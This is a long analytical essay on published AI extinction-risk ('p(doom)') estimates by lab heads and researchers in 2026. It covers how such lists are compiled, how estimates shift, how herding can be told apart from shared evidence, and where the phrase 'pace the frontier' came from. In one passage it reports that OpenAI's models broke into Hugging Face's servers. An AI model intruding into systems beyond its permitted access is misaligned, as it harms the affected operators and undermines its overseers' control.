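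Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It groups people by whether they think outside control of AI can work, so two people who both say 20% can be in different groups. It is the only one of the five collections that marks conflicts of interest. The mark covers anyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI, so it doesn't separate serving executives from founders who have left. The chart credits its figures collectively to interviews, surveys, social media posts and other public statements, and advises caution in comparing them.

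The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, collected quotations instead of percentages. He focused on Big Tech because he thought its leaders' views had received too little coverage, but he also included Anthropic and OpenAI. He quotes six chief executives: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Pichai, Amodei and Altman. Only Amodei gives a probability. Readers sent in some of the quotations, and the most recent is from December 2024.

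The Future of Life Institute chose eight AI developers for its 2025 record whether or not their leaders had spoken about AI risk, so the record also includes leaders' silence. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and the Chinese government has told the company not to talk to the media without approval. The leaders of Alibaba Cloud also rarely discuss extreme risks. But the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai signed the institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, almost a year before the American lab heads endorsed a slower pace. The institute campaigns on these risks, so it was partly recording who had supported its own campaign.

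The table compares the four collections that name particular executives in their text.

| Collection | Heads of major AI or Big Tech companies | Date | Original words | Outcome, horizon and conditions | Repeat estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2 | Only through links to sources | Only through links to sources | A general warning that they vary | A note on Hinton |
| Volunteers' table | 4 | 30 of 39 entries | A few footnotes | A few footnotes | A note on Hendrycks |
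| Lovely | 6 | Usually month and year | Yes, often with the question | Only if the speaker gave them | Several for Altman |
| Future of Life Institute | 8 | Usually a year | Short extracts | Only if the speaker gave them | Several for Altman and Musk |

Even the dates in these lists need checking. The Future of Life Institute puts the wrong year on at least three of its sources. For example, it dates a warning by Hassabis to 2024, but *The Guardian* published it in October 2023.

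### From the original words to a percentage

In October 2023 a podcast interviewer asked Amodei for his P(doom). He put the chance that something "goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, as Lovely records. His estimate combined the risks from model failures, misuse by people or governments, conflicts that AI might provoke, and other ways society might fail to cope. He gave no time frame, and a catastrophe could fit his description without causing extinction.

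When another interviewer asked in November 2024, Amodei gave no number and said that people should measure risks as they arise. In September 2025 he gave the 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The volunteers' table has one entry for all of this, a range of 10% to 25% dated 17 September 2025. The range comes from 2023, and the entry omits his refusal to give a number in 2024. Readers can't tell from it whether he had become more worried, had simplified his earlier range or had changed nothing.

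Musk's figure has an even more complicated history. In September 2023 he told US senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". At a conference in March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. That October, according to the Future of Life Institute, he told a summit in Saudi Arabia that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". Axios' "around 20%" is the top of this range.

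Someone who believes 20% can truthfully say "above zero", so these remarks don't show that Musk's estimate rose. They also aren't independent of Hinton's, and Hinton later remarked that he happened to agree with Musk. On a list, the two men look like separate sources for 10% to 20%, but each has mentioned the other when giving his figure. Musk was already calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, so this doesn't show that he took his concern from Hinton.

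The list gives ">0%" for both Altman and Hassabis. Altman's entry comes from an October 2025 interview in which he called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis's comes from a February 2024 podcast in which he called it "worth researching really carefully". The matching entries show only that neither man thinks the risk is zero, and almost everyone else on the list agrees with that, including LeCun.

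LeCun's entry is less than 0.01%, but the volunteers supplied that number. He said that AI was less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid. More recently he said a catastrophe was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. Most people think nuclear war is far more likely than a deadly asteroid, so the later remark is consistent with a much higher estimate, but it doesn't show that his estimate went up.

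Shane Legg's entry, about 5% to 50%, is dated 23 May 2025, which is when a volunteer looked up the page. Legg made the remark in 2011. Sorting the table by date would place him more than a year after Hassabis, whose entry is from February 2024, although Legg spoke more than twelve years earlier.

Quotations can also mislead when part of them is left out. Altman predicted in June 2015 that AI would probably destroy the world, but added that people would build "great companies" first. Lovely includes the second half, which makes the remark sound at least partly like a joke, but the Future of Life Institute omits it.

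In a 2023 television interview, Pichai said humanity might lose control of the technology it was developing. The broadcaster's voice-over then explained that he meant control over disinformation and fake images. A compiler who used only Pichai's words would probably classify him as worried about an AI takeover, while one who accepted the voice-over would not. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential risk" the same year, but defined this as very many people being harmed or killed, which is much broader than extinction.

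### Different questions on one scale

A list sorted by percentage can rank an estimate without a deadline above a more alarming one that has a deadline. For example, it would put Musk's 20%, which has no deadline, above Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which covers only ten years. If Musk's figure covered the period up to 2100 and the risk were the same every year, it would amount to only about 3% for the next ten years.

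The conditions attached to an estimate can matter even more. In September 2026, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave an estimate of about 50% in an interview, but set no time limit. Klainerman (2026) noted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the researchers were making different assumptions.

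*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of three competing labs in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 5.8% if they all follow a common rule. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Someone who accepted the model and thought the two cases equally likely could honestly give 75%, 6% or 40%, depending on whether the question assumed a race, a common rule or neither.

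The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, avoids many of these problems by defining the outcome, the deadline and the conditions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause more than 10% of the world's population to die within a five-year period. The table gives their median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

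| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, although the same panel gave both. The definition of harm makes a similar difference. The median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. An executive who says 10% could therefore be far more or far less worried than the experts, depending on what he means.

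### What the lists establish

The lists establish that the warnings exist. Amodei and Musk have both given public estimates of at least 10%, and other lab heads have expressed serious concern without giving a number. The lists also show wide disagreement, from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to more than 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. So where the lab heads agree, they are not simply repeating a view that everyone in AI holds.

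Lovely's collection is more informative about executives because it lets readers compare what they said in the same year. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "Lights out for all of us". In June Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). Amodei gave his 10% to 25% in October, and a profile in November quoted Huang as saying he had never worried about the technology at all. All four men had seen ChatGPT and read the same news, so public evidence alone can't explain such different statements.

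Private evidence doesn't easily explain them either. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so Nadella probably knew more about the models than almost any other outsider. He and Altman may have interpreted similar evidence differently, or had different reasons to sound worried. Nadella's customers were mostly businesses that wanted reliable software, while OpenAI was still known for its ambition to build something far more powerful.

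The contrast between Nadella and Altman is less sharp if one reads several statements by each. Nadella said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem", four months before he said he wasn't worried. Altman didn't mention extinction when senators asked about his worst fears in May 2023, but he signed the joint statement on extinction later that month. A list containing only Nadella's February remark and Altman's testimony would have made Nadella look more worried than Altman.

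### Agreement among language models

None of this shows whether the estimates are independent. A long list of similar figures can be misleading, as an experiment with language models shows. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%.

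The 241 matching estimates came from models trained on much of the same writing, probably including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concluded that the answers were unlikely to be independent judgements, although the same agreement among people would look like overwhelming confirmation. The models weren't shown each other's answers, so their agreement didn't require any copying during the experiment.

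Newer models also agreed more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date, although the newer models didn't give higher estimates. Kauk suggested that newer models might share more training data or similar training methods. They might also understand their own abilities better, though the experiment doesn't show this. If lab heads' estimates converged in the same way over a year, the cause could be herding, or the lab heads could have read more of the same material.

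Executives' estimates may now come back to them through AI models. Compilers put the estimates on lists, developers train models on the web pages containing those lists, and people who ask a model for a second opinion get an answer close to 10%. A lab head who asked a model would probably think he had found independent support for his view.

### Missing people and missing changes

Most of the lists give one figure for each person, so they don't show how estimates have changed. A footnote in the volunteers' table says that Dan Hendrycks's figure of more than 80% was up from about 20% two years earlier, but few other entries include earlier figures. Old figures can also refer to a very different situation. Axios pointed out in September 2026 that the circumstances behind these estimates had changed dramatically in a year, because AI had become much more autonomous and much better at hacking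 and AI research.

Hinton's entry helps to separate copying from evidence because the volunteers list both his own impression and the lower figure he reached after considering other people's views. If every lab head had given both figures, an outsider could see how far each had moved towards their peers. For everyone else, the lists have at most one of the two, and it is usually unlabelled.

Lists of estimates also leave out people who refuse to give a number. Sceptics are probably more likely to refuse, since many of them think such estimates have no scientific basis, and their absence would make a list's average too high. But an executive with a very high private estimate also has reason to withhold it, because it would frighten investors and lead people to ask why he is still building the technology. Omissions of this kind would make the average too low, and the lists don't show which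 kind is more common.

Similar problems affect surveys that publish people's names. PauseAI's entry for AI safety researchers comes from 44 respondents to a 2021 survey. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the forum post about the survey, suggested that publicity might select for lower estimates and that knowing who ran the survey might have influenced the answers.

### What researchers say in surveys

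Surveys of AI researchers can provide a comparison group. Many researchers read the same papers and news as the lab heads, but they don't have to reassure investors or negotiate with governments. If the researchers are equally worried, the executives' particular incentives are less likely to fully explain their risk statements.

The most often quoted survey, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. In it, 1,321 researchers answered the question that Kauk later put to the language models. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Musk's 10% to 20% is well above their median but close to their mean. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defended the survey by saying that four versions of the question had produced similar results, with a median of 10% for one version and 5% for the rest.

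Critics questioned whether the respondents were representative and whether they had answered carefully. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a researcher who had ignored the invitation speculated that people keen to make their voices heard were more likely to respond. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Similar answers to several versions of a question don't show that respondents were careful, because a person can give the same rough guess to each.

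In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This makes the lab heads' calls for a slower pace look less like a view held only by chief executives. It doesn't show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone could want a slower pace whether they put the probability at 2% or 50%. Any researchers who answered after 12 September could also have read the lab heads' statements first.

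How a question is asked affects how worried people seem. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers, found that their concerns were more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already causing harm. But journalists often ask lab heads specifically about extinction, so some of the executives' agreement comes from answering the same question.

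The 272 experts who estimated the 24 kinds of risk answered anonymously in three rounds, which was meant to limit the influence of individual interests (University of Queensland, 2026). Anonymity should reduce reputational herding, but it doesn't prevent learning or simple imitation, because studies of this type usually show participants a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The Zurich students who saw one another's estimates converged under similar conditions.

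The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a better comparison because it also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over a few months or years, whose careers generally don't depend on AI. They put the chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion at 70% by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the general public. People without a stake in the AI industry can evidently expect serious harm from it. But an accident that kills 50 people is so much smaller than extinction that these estimates help little in judging whether the lab heads' estimates are reasonable.

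Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were also concerned about a possible threat to human survival. They hadn't seen the labs' private test results, so public news must be enough to cause concern. But by the time the university published the poll on 30 September, that news included the lab heads' own warnings.

### Why insiders might differ from outsiders

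*The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared Anthropic staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. The 2030 question was about capability rather than danger, but a gap in risk estimates would raise the same problem of interpretation.

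The survey results fit three explanations. One is private signals, because Anthropic's staff may have used better models than the public had seen. Another is selection, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job there. The third is herding, because employees hear their chief executive and colleagues predict rapid progress every week, and few want to be the one who doubts it.

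The same explanations apply to the gap between Amodei's 25% and the researchers' median of 5%, but a simpler one is that the estimates cover different outcomes. Amodei's original range included misuse and conflict between states, while the researchers' question was about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Private evidence he saw inside Anthropic in 2026 can't explain the gap, because he had already given a range of up to 25% in October 2023.

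Selection could produce a large gap even if lab heads were no more worried than researchers. Suppose ten lab heads privately put the risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 25%. Their median is 5%, the same as the researchers'. If only those above 10% are willing to name a figure in public, the published estimates average 19%, even though no lab head has copied another or seen anything that researchers haven't.

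Researchers at the labs see some of the same private evidence as their chief executives, but their estimates don't clearly separate herding from common information either. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He and Hubinger work for rival companies and named the same threshold. They could have reached it from similar test results, but both had chosen to work on AI safety, and Hubinger's post had made 10% the number people were discussing. Both figures are also minimums, so their actual estimates could differ widely.

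Private signals should make insiders better forecasters, and outsiders can check this. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If lab staff had answered the same question much more accurately, private evidence would be a more plausible reason for their different views on the future, but they could still be wrong about catastrophe.

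### Whether the numbers mean anything

The economist Tim Harford thinks people should be wary of such estimates. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) described P(doom) as what people get when they make up a number to avoid keeping a complicated problem in their heads. He drew on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts often make vague predictions and rarely have to answer for them. Tetlock's remedy was to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford pointed out that this doesn't work well when the outcome is everyone's death.

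Harford also argued that people make predictions for many reasons other than accuracy, such as attracting attention or improving their reputation. He retold the story of an astrologer who saved himself from execution by telling King Louis XI of France that his own death would come three days before the king's. A chief executive's P(doom) may likewise be an attempt to influence regulators or recruits. If so, several chief executives could give similar figures only because they want similar things.

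The best reply starts with an example from Harford's own article, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. In this project, which involves Tetlock, AI systems forecast disasters ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of 10% of the world's population. Smaller disasters happen often enough for people to check the forecasts, and a forecaster's record on them may help people judge its forecasts of larger ones. The project estimates the probability of the largest disaster at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

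People who decline to give a number still have to judge how large the risk is. Altman must have at least a rough idea of the size of the extinction risk to call it unacceptable, but nobody can compare that idea with Hassabis's or tell whether it has changed since July. A number with a definition and a deadline would make both possible. This reply supports the Forecasting Research Institute's kind of question far more than the figures on the lists, most of which have neither a definition nor a deadline.

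Some evidence suggests that people with high risk estimates can forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for the year's AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. But predicting a benchmark score a year ahead mainly requires knowing how fast scores have been rising, and extinction has no such trend to extend.

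## What a proper collection of statements could show

Matching percentages are weak evidence of copying because people choose from so few of them. Two executives who each pick at random from 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 50% will match one time in five. Matching sentences are stronger evidence. If a point takes eight words and each word has three equally good options, there are 6,561 possible sentences, so a second speaker who makes the same point independently has a 1 in 6,561 chance of choosing the same one. Stock phrases such as "risk of extinction" recur much more often because people don't build them word by word. But two people who respond to the same event have no particular reason to use the same unusual sentence, so shared wording can reveal contact when timing can't.

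### Copying among news sites

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2020) used this idea to measure copying among French news outlets. Outlets that cover the same election or fire are reacting to a common shock, so similar articles at similar times are not evidence of copying. The researchers collected everything the main French outlets published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents, along with the dispatches of two news agencies. One program sorted the documents by vocabulary into about 25,000 stories, each about a single event. A second program compared every article with all the earlier ones on the same event and marked identical passages. A third looked for acknowledgements, such as "as revealed by *The New York Times*".

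Cagé and colleagues reported in a 2019 version of the study that only 32.6% of the text was original. In a quarter of cases another outlet published the news within four minutes, although the average was 169 minutes. The fastest outlets copied most, and articles from the slowest twentieth were nearly twice as original as those from the fastest.

Much of the copied text came from the news agencies, whose dispatches outlets pay to reuse. Two newspapers that paste in the same dispatch will share whole sentences even if neither has read the other. Cagé and colleagues could recognise this because they had the dispatches. Excluding the agency material, the average share of text copied from other outlets was 16%. This is a lower bound, because the program missed anything an outlet had reworded. Outlets named the competitor whose words they had used in only 3.4% of documents.

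Identical wording shows that the second writer had seen the first text, or that both had seen a third, but the second writer may still have had independent evidence. For example, a newspaper that copies two sentences from a rival may also have its own reporter at the scene. On average, an outlet that copied an article reproduced only 9.4% of it.

*Unmitigated?* reviewed corporate statements about AI risk. To look for copying among them, a researcher would have to compare the passages themselves in order of publication, along with any sources their writers might have had in common.

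### Where "pace the frontier" came from

The phrase "pace the frontier" was already almost seven weeks old when Dario Amodei published it on the morning of Saturday 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, who endorsed Amodei's essay that day, repeated the phrase two and a half hours later. On Sunday, Altman wrote that slowing down would have a cost and would be worth it. A Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), described him as "echoing the language" of Amodei. Anyone who started collecting statements that weekend would have come to the same conclusion, because they would have missed the phrase's earlier use.

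| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Wording | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | "pause" | A way for the whole world to pause together |
| 28 July | Employees of several labs | "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | Government help to develop the tools for slowing down |
| By 29 July | OpenAI | "pace the rate of AI advancement" | The ability to slow down at some future point |
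| 29 July | Altman | "the need to pace it" | A slower pace as models become more capable |
| 12 September | Amodei | "pacing the frontier" | Slower improvement of AI models, starting now |
| 12 September | Altman | "pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators with the same access as employees |

The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on a Tuesday. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,200 people, including Amodei, had signed it by the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and on the Wednesday Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. So when Altman "echoed" Amodei in September, he was using a phrase that his own company may have helped to write, though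 his comment to reporters doesn't show which words came from OpenAI. Both men could have taken the phrase from the letter.

The table also suggests that the letter spread the word "pace". In June, Anthropic had called for a way to "pause", but it used "pace" when it endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted the choice of "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" among the letter's key moves.

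"Pace the rate" is a slightly odd expression, because a pace is already a rate. OpenAI used it in its endorsement, and Altman used it on a podcast that July ("pace the rate of AI development"). In September Amodei wrote of "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement". By the reasoning applied to the misspelled tags on Flickr, Amodei, rather than Altman, would be the one copying. That conclusion and the case for Altman as the follower each rest on three ordinary words, which is too little evidence for either.

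Matching words would also pick out the wrong person. Neither Elon Musk nor Demis Hassabis used "pace" in the replies that Berkowitz quoted, so a search for the word would flag only Altman, although he is the one with a record of using it before the essay. Musk is a better candidate for having followed Amodei. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was conspicuously missing from the letter in July, so Musk's reply didn't continue any position the company had taken there.

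According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined in a little later and welcomed "deliberate pacing". His phrase is closer to the letter's "deliberately pace" than to the title of Amodei's essay, but by then he could have read both.

### Borrowed words and borrowed judgments

The phrase stayed the same, but its meaning changed. In July the signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if this became necessary. By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down straight away. A program that measured agreement by matching words would rate the two documents as agreeing and miss this change.

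People who signed the same letter also disagreed about what it implied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. In a comment on a September copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, warned that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

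The letter's wording made this possible. Mowshowitz, who supported it, pointed out that people could sign without accepting any particular view of the risks. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the most pessimistic people in the field, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies' servers or the replacement of humanity. People with such different fears can all use the phrase, so it will spread easily, and its spread is weak evidence of how large any of them thinks the danger is.

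Altman also had his own reasons for concern, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Axios reported that he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training. In his first reply to Amodei, quoted in full in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". That is consistent with a judgment formed inside OpenAI, although a chief executive has an obvious motive for saying that he had the idea before his rival's essay came out.

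Like Amodei, Altman said on Sunday that pacing didn't mean stopping. But he named the concentration of power in one company or country as a danger alongside loss of control, and he revealed that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before runs likely to make a model much more capable. The two men differ less over antitrust law than it might seem. As Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei wanted a waiver so that labs could coordinate. But Amodei's first step, admitting outside evaluators, didn't depend on one.

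Text comparison can also miss borrowed judgments. If an executive takes a rival's estimate on trust and explains it in his own words, the wording won't show that he borrowed it. A shared phrase doesn't always mean contact, either. If the press offices of two labs draft statements with language models trained on much the same text, both may publish the same expression without having read each other's statements.

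### What to collect

A statement corpus (a dated, sourced collection made by a stated rule) has to include the executives' own words and the open letters, incident reports and news stories that they could all have read. It also has to start well before the episode of interest. A corpus that covered only the executives' words, or that began on 1 September, would miss the July letter and make Amodei appear to be the source of "pace the frontier".

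The researcher should choose the executives before reading their statements. One workable rule would be to include the head of each company that had one of the ten highest-scoring models on a named independent test on a fixed date. If a company replaces its chief executive, the successor is added. The collection should also keep executives who never discuss catastrophe, which existing lists mostly fail to do.

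The corpus should also cover every public appearance each executive made in the period: interviews, testimony, calls with investors, speeches, essays and posts, including those in which risk never came up. Without the appearances that didn't mention risk, nobody can tell whether an executive who issued five warnings in a month had become more worried or had merely given more interviews.

Web pages change, so the researcher also needs dated copies. One copy of the open letter lists 1,171 signatories and the September copy lists 1,386, with Sutskever's comment near the top.

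For each statement, the corpus should record the circumstances and the exact claim. The table does this for Altman's first reply to Amodei.

| What to record | Altman's post of 12 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time | 12:30 p.m. Eastern, two and a half hours after the essay |
| Audience | The general public, on X |
| Prompted or volunteered | Volunteered, but in response to the essay |
| Hazard | None named |
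| Horizon | None |
| Conditions | None |
| Peers named | Amodei |
| Earlier source for the wording | The open letter of 28 July |

The entries for hazard, horizon and conditions are empty. The post is evidence about Altman's position on pacing and evaluators, but a researcher would be wrong to score it as agreement about the probability of catastrophe.

A speaker's reputation will influence how a coder who knows the speaker interprets a statement. The coder may assume that "serious" risks means extinction when Amodei says it and job losses when Jensen Huang does. At least two people should therefore code each passage separately, after a third has removed the names, companies and dates. The dates matter because a coder who knows that one statement followed another may read the later one as a reply. Coders will still recognize the speakers in some passages, and the researcher can check whether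 the results change when those passages are left out.

The coders' rate of agreement needs a correction for chance. Suppose each coder labels 80% of passages "not about catastrophe". Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of passages (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement of 84% would then be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Shared questions and selective headlines

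Interviewers can make executives appear to converge. Suppose six executives privately put some risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%. Journalists ask each of them whether it is "around 10%", and each gives an answer halfway between their private figure and 10%. The published answers are 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%. The range has halved, as it would have if the executives had given half weight to a peer who said 10%, although none of them has heard another's answer.

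The remedy is to record each question word for word, so that a researcher can compare answers to questions that contained a figure with answers to open questions such as "How likely is it?" This comparison is imperfect because journalists take their figures from the news, and the same news may have changed the executive's mind. An interviewer could do better by choosing the figure at random, mentioning 5% in some interviews and 20% in others. If executives give higher estimates after hearing the higher figure, part of their agreement comes from the questions.

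Journalists also ask one executive to respond to another. The answer then appears a day after the first executive's statement, names that executive and deals with the same subject. In the corpus it would look like influence unless the entry showed that a reporter had asked about it.

Editors add another distortion when they choose what to print. Suppose six executives each give one talk a week for 50 weeks and warn of catastrophe in one talk out of five, regardless of the news. That makes 60 warnings, or an average of 1.2 a week. Newspapers report every warning in the five weeks after a major incident but only one in ten in the other 45 weeks. Their readers see 1.2 warnings a week after the incident and 0.12 in ordinary weeks. The executives seem to become ten times as vocal, all at the same time, though their behaviour never changed. Transcripts of all 300 talks would correct this, but a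 larger collection of press quotations would not.

### Six executives over 24 months

Suppose a researcher builds this corpus and obtains one risk estimate a month from each of six executives for two years, or 144 estimates. That is optimistic, because most executives rarely or never give a number. The researcher would probably have to score the severity of each statement instead, and would still have gaps for the months when an executive said nothing. Filling a gap with the executive's previous statement would make views look steadier than they are.

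Checking whether an executive's estimate rises with the average of the other five cannot by itself distinguish herding from common information, because both can produce the same slope. If six executives never copy, their personal ups and downs have a variance of 16, and they all respond to a common shock with a variance of 8, then any two executives' estimates have a covariance of 8. The average of five others has a variance of 8 + 16/5, or 11.2, so the slope is 8/11.2, about 0.71. Half imitation with no common shock gives the same slope because the variances and covariances match, as they did for the four lab heads in the earlier example.

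Economists often account for common shocks by adding month effects. They allow each month its own general level of concern and study only how executives differ from it. If an incident in July raises everyone's estimate by 5 points, the July effect absorbs the increase.

Month effects also absorb any influence that everyone feels in the same month. In Manski's model with half imitation, an executive's estimate is

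y = 0.5·m + d·x + e

where m is the month's average estimate, x the shared evidence and e the executive's personal term. Subtracting the month's average removes both 0.5·m and d·x, because they are the same for all six. What remains is e minus the average of the six personal terms. It would be the same if the weight on the group were 0 or 0.9, so the remaining data contain no information about copying.

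The events of autumn 2026 would disappear in this way. Amodei's essay and the three replies all fall in September. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Altman and Amodei published within hours of each other on 30 November. The November effect would remove whatever their statements had in common, whether it came from recent cyberattacks, the anniversary of ChatGPT or their influence on each other. It would leave only the differences, such as Amodei's decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

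A researcher who still regresses each estimate on the other five's average, with month effects included, will get an answer. It will be exactly −5, whatever the executives did. Let o be the average of the other five. The six estimates add up to 6·m, so the other five add up to 6·m − y, and

o = (6·m − y)/5

Rearranging gives

y = 6·m − 5·o

The term 6·m is the same for everyone in a given month, so the month effect absorbs it and leaves a slope of −5 on o. The fit is perfect because the equation is only arithmetic. If the estimates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%, the average is 12%. The executive who says 22% is 10 points above that average, and the other five average 10%, which is 2 points below it. The executive who says 2% is 10 points below the average, and the other five average 14%, which is 2 points above it. In both cases, the executive's distance from the average is −5 times that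 of the others.

Angrist's slope of −4 for five lab heads in a single group comes from the same arithmetic. Adding control variables can't help, because the equation leaves no variation for them to explain, and neither can adding more months. The only exception is when all six executives agree exactly in every month, because then there is no slope to calculate.

### Using last month's statements

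An obvious repair is to ask whether executives respond to what the others said a month earlier. People's views also persist, so the researcher has to allow for each executive's own previous estimate:

this month's estimate = month effect + r × own estimate last month + q × others' average last month + personal term

Here r measures persistence and q measures influence. Last month's average of the others is last month's total minus the executive's own estimate that month, divided by five. The total is the same for everyone, so the month effect absorbs it, and the executive's own estimate has a coefficient of r − q/5. The data therefore determine r − q/5, but not r or q separately.

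For example, executives with a persistence of 0.8 who ignore one another produce a coefficient of 0.8. Executives with a persistence of 0.9 who raise their estimates by half a point for every point the others rose produce 0.9 − 0.5/5, which is also 0.8. A researcher who included the others' average but not persistence would find a slope of −4 in both cases, and might report that executives react against their peers.

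Without month effects, the data could separate r from q, but only if the researcher assumed that common news reached all the executives at the same time and did not keep arriving over several months. This assumption would fail if the lab heads' lawyers worked at different speeds.

### Measuring who follows whom

The arithmetic problem arises because everyone's peer group is "the other five". It goes away if executives pay attention to different people. Suppose B and C often discuss A's statements, while D, E and F never do. A raises his estimate by 10 points in March, and in April B and C raise theirs by 3 points more than D, E and F do. A month effect can't explain the gap, because it is the same for all of them.

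A researcher can build such a map of attention from the corpus's record of which peers each executive names. The researcher should build it from the first year's statements and test it on the second year's. Otherwise, the same reply could be used both to identify an executive as a follower and to prove that he followed. But if executives acknowledge their sources as rarely as French journalists did, most of the links will be missing.

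The test also requires that B and C differ from the others only in their attention to A. They may follow A because their models resemble his, so the evidence that alarmed him in March could alarm them in April even if he had said nothing. The researcher can check whether their risk estimates had already begun to rise in February, before A spoke. An early rise would not rule out A's influence, however, because he might have persuaded them privately in January. If all five executives follow A equally, the month effect absorbs their common response and the comparison shows no difference.

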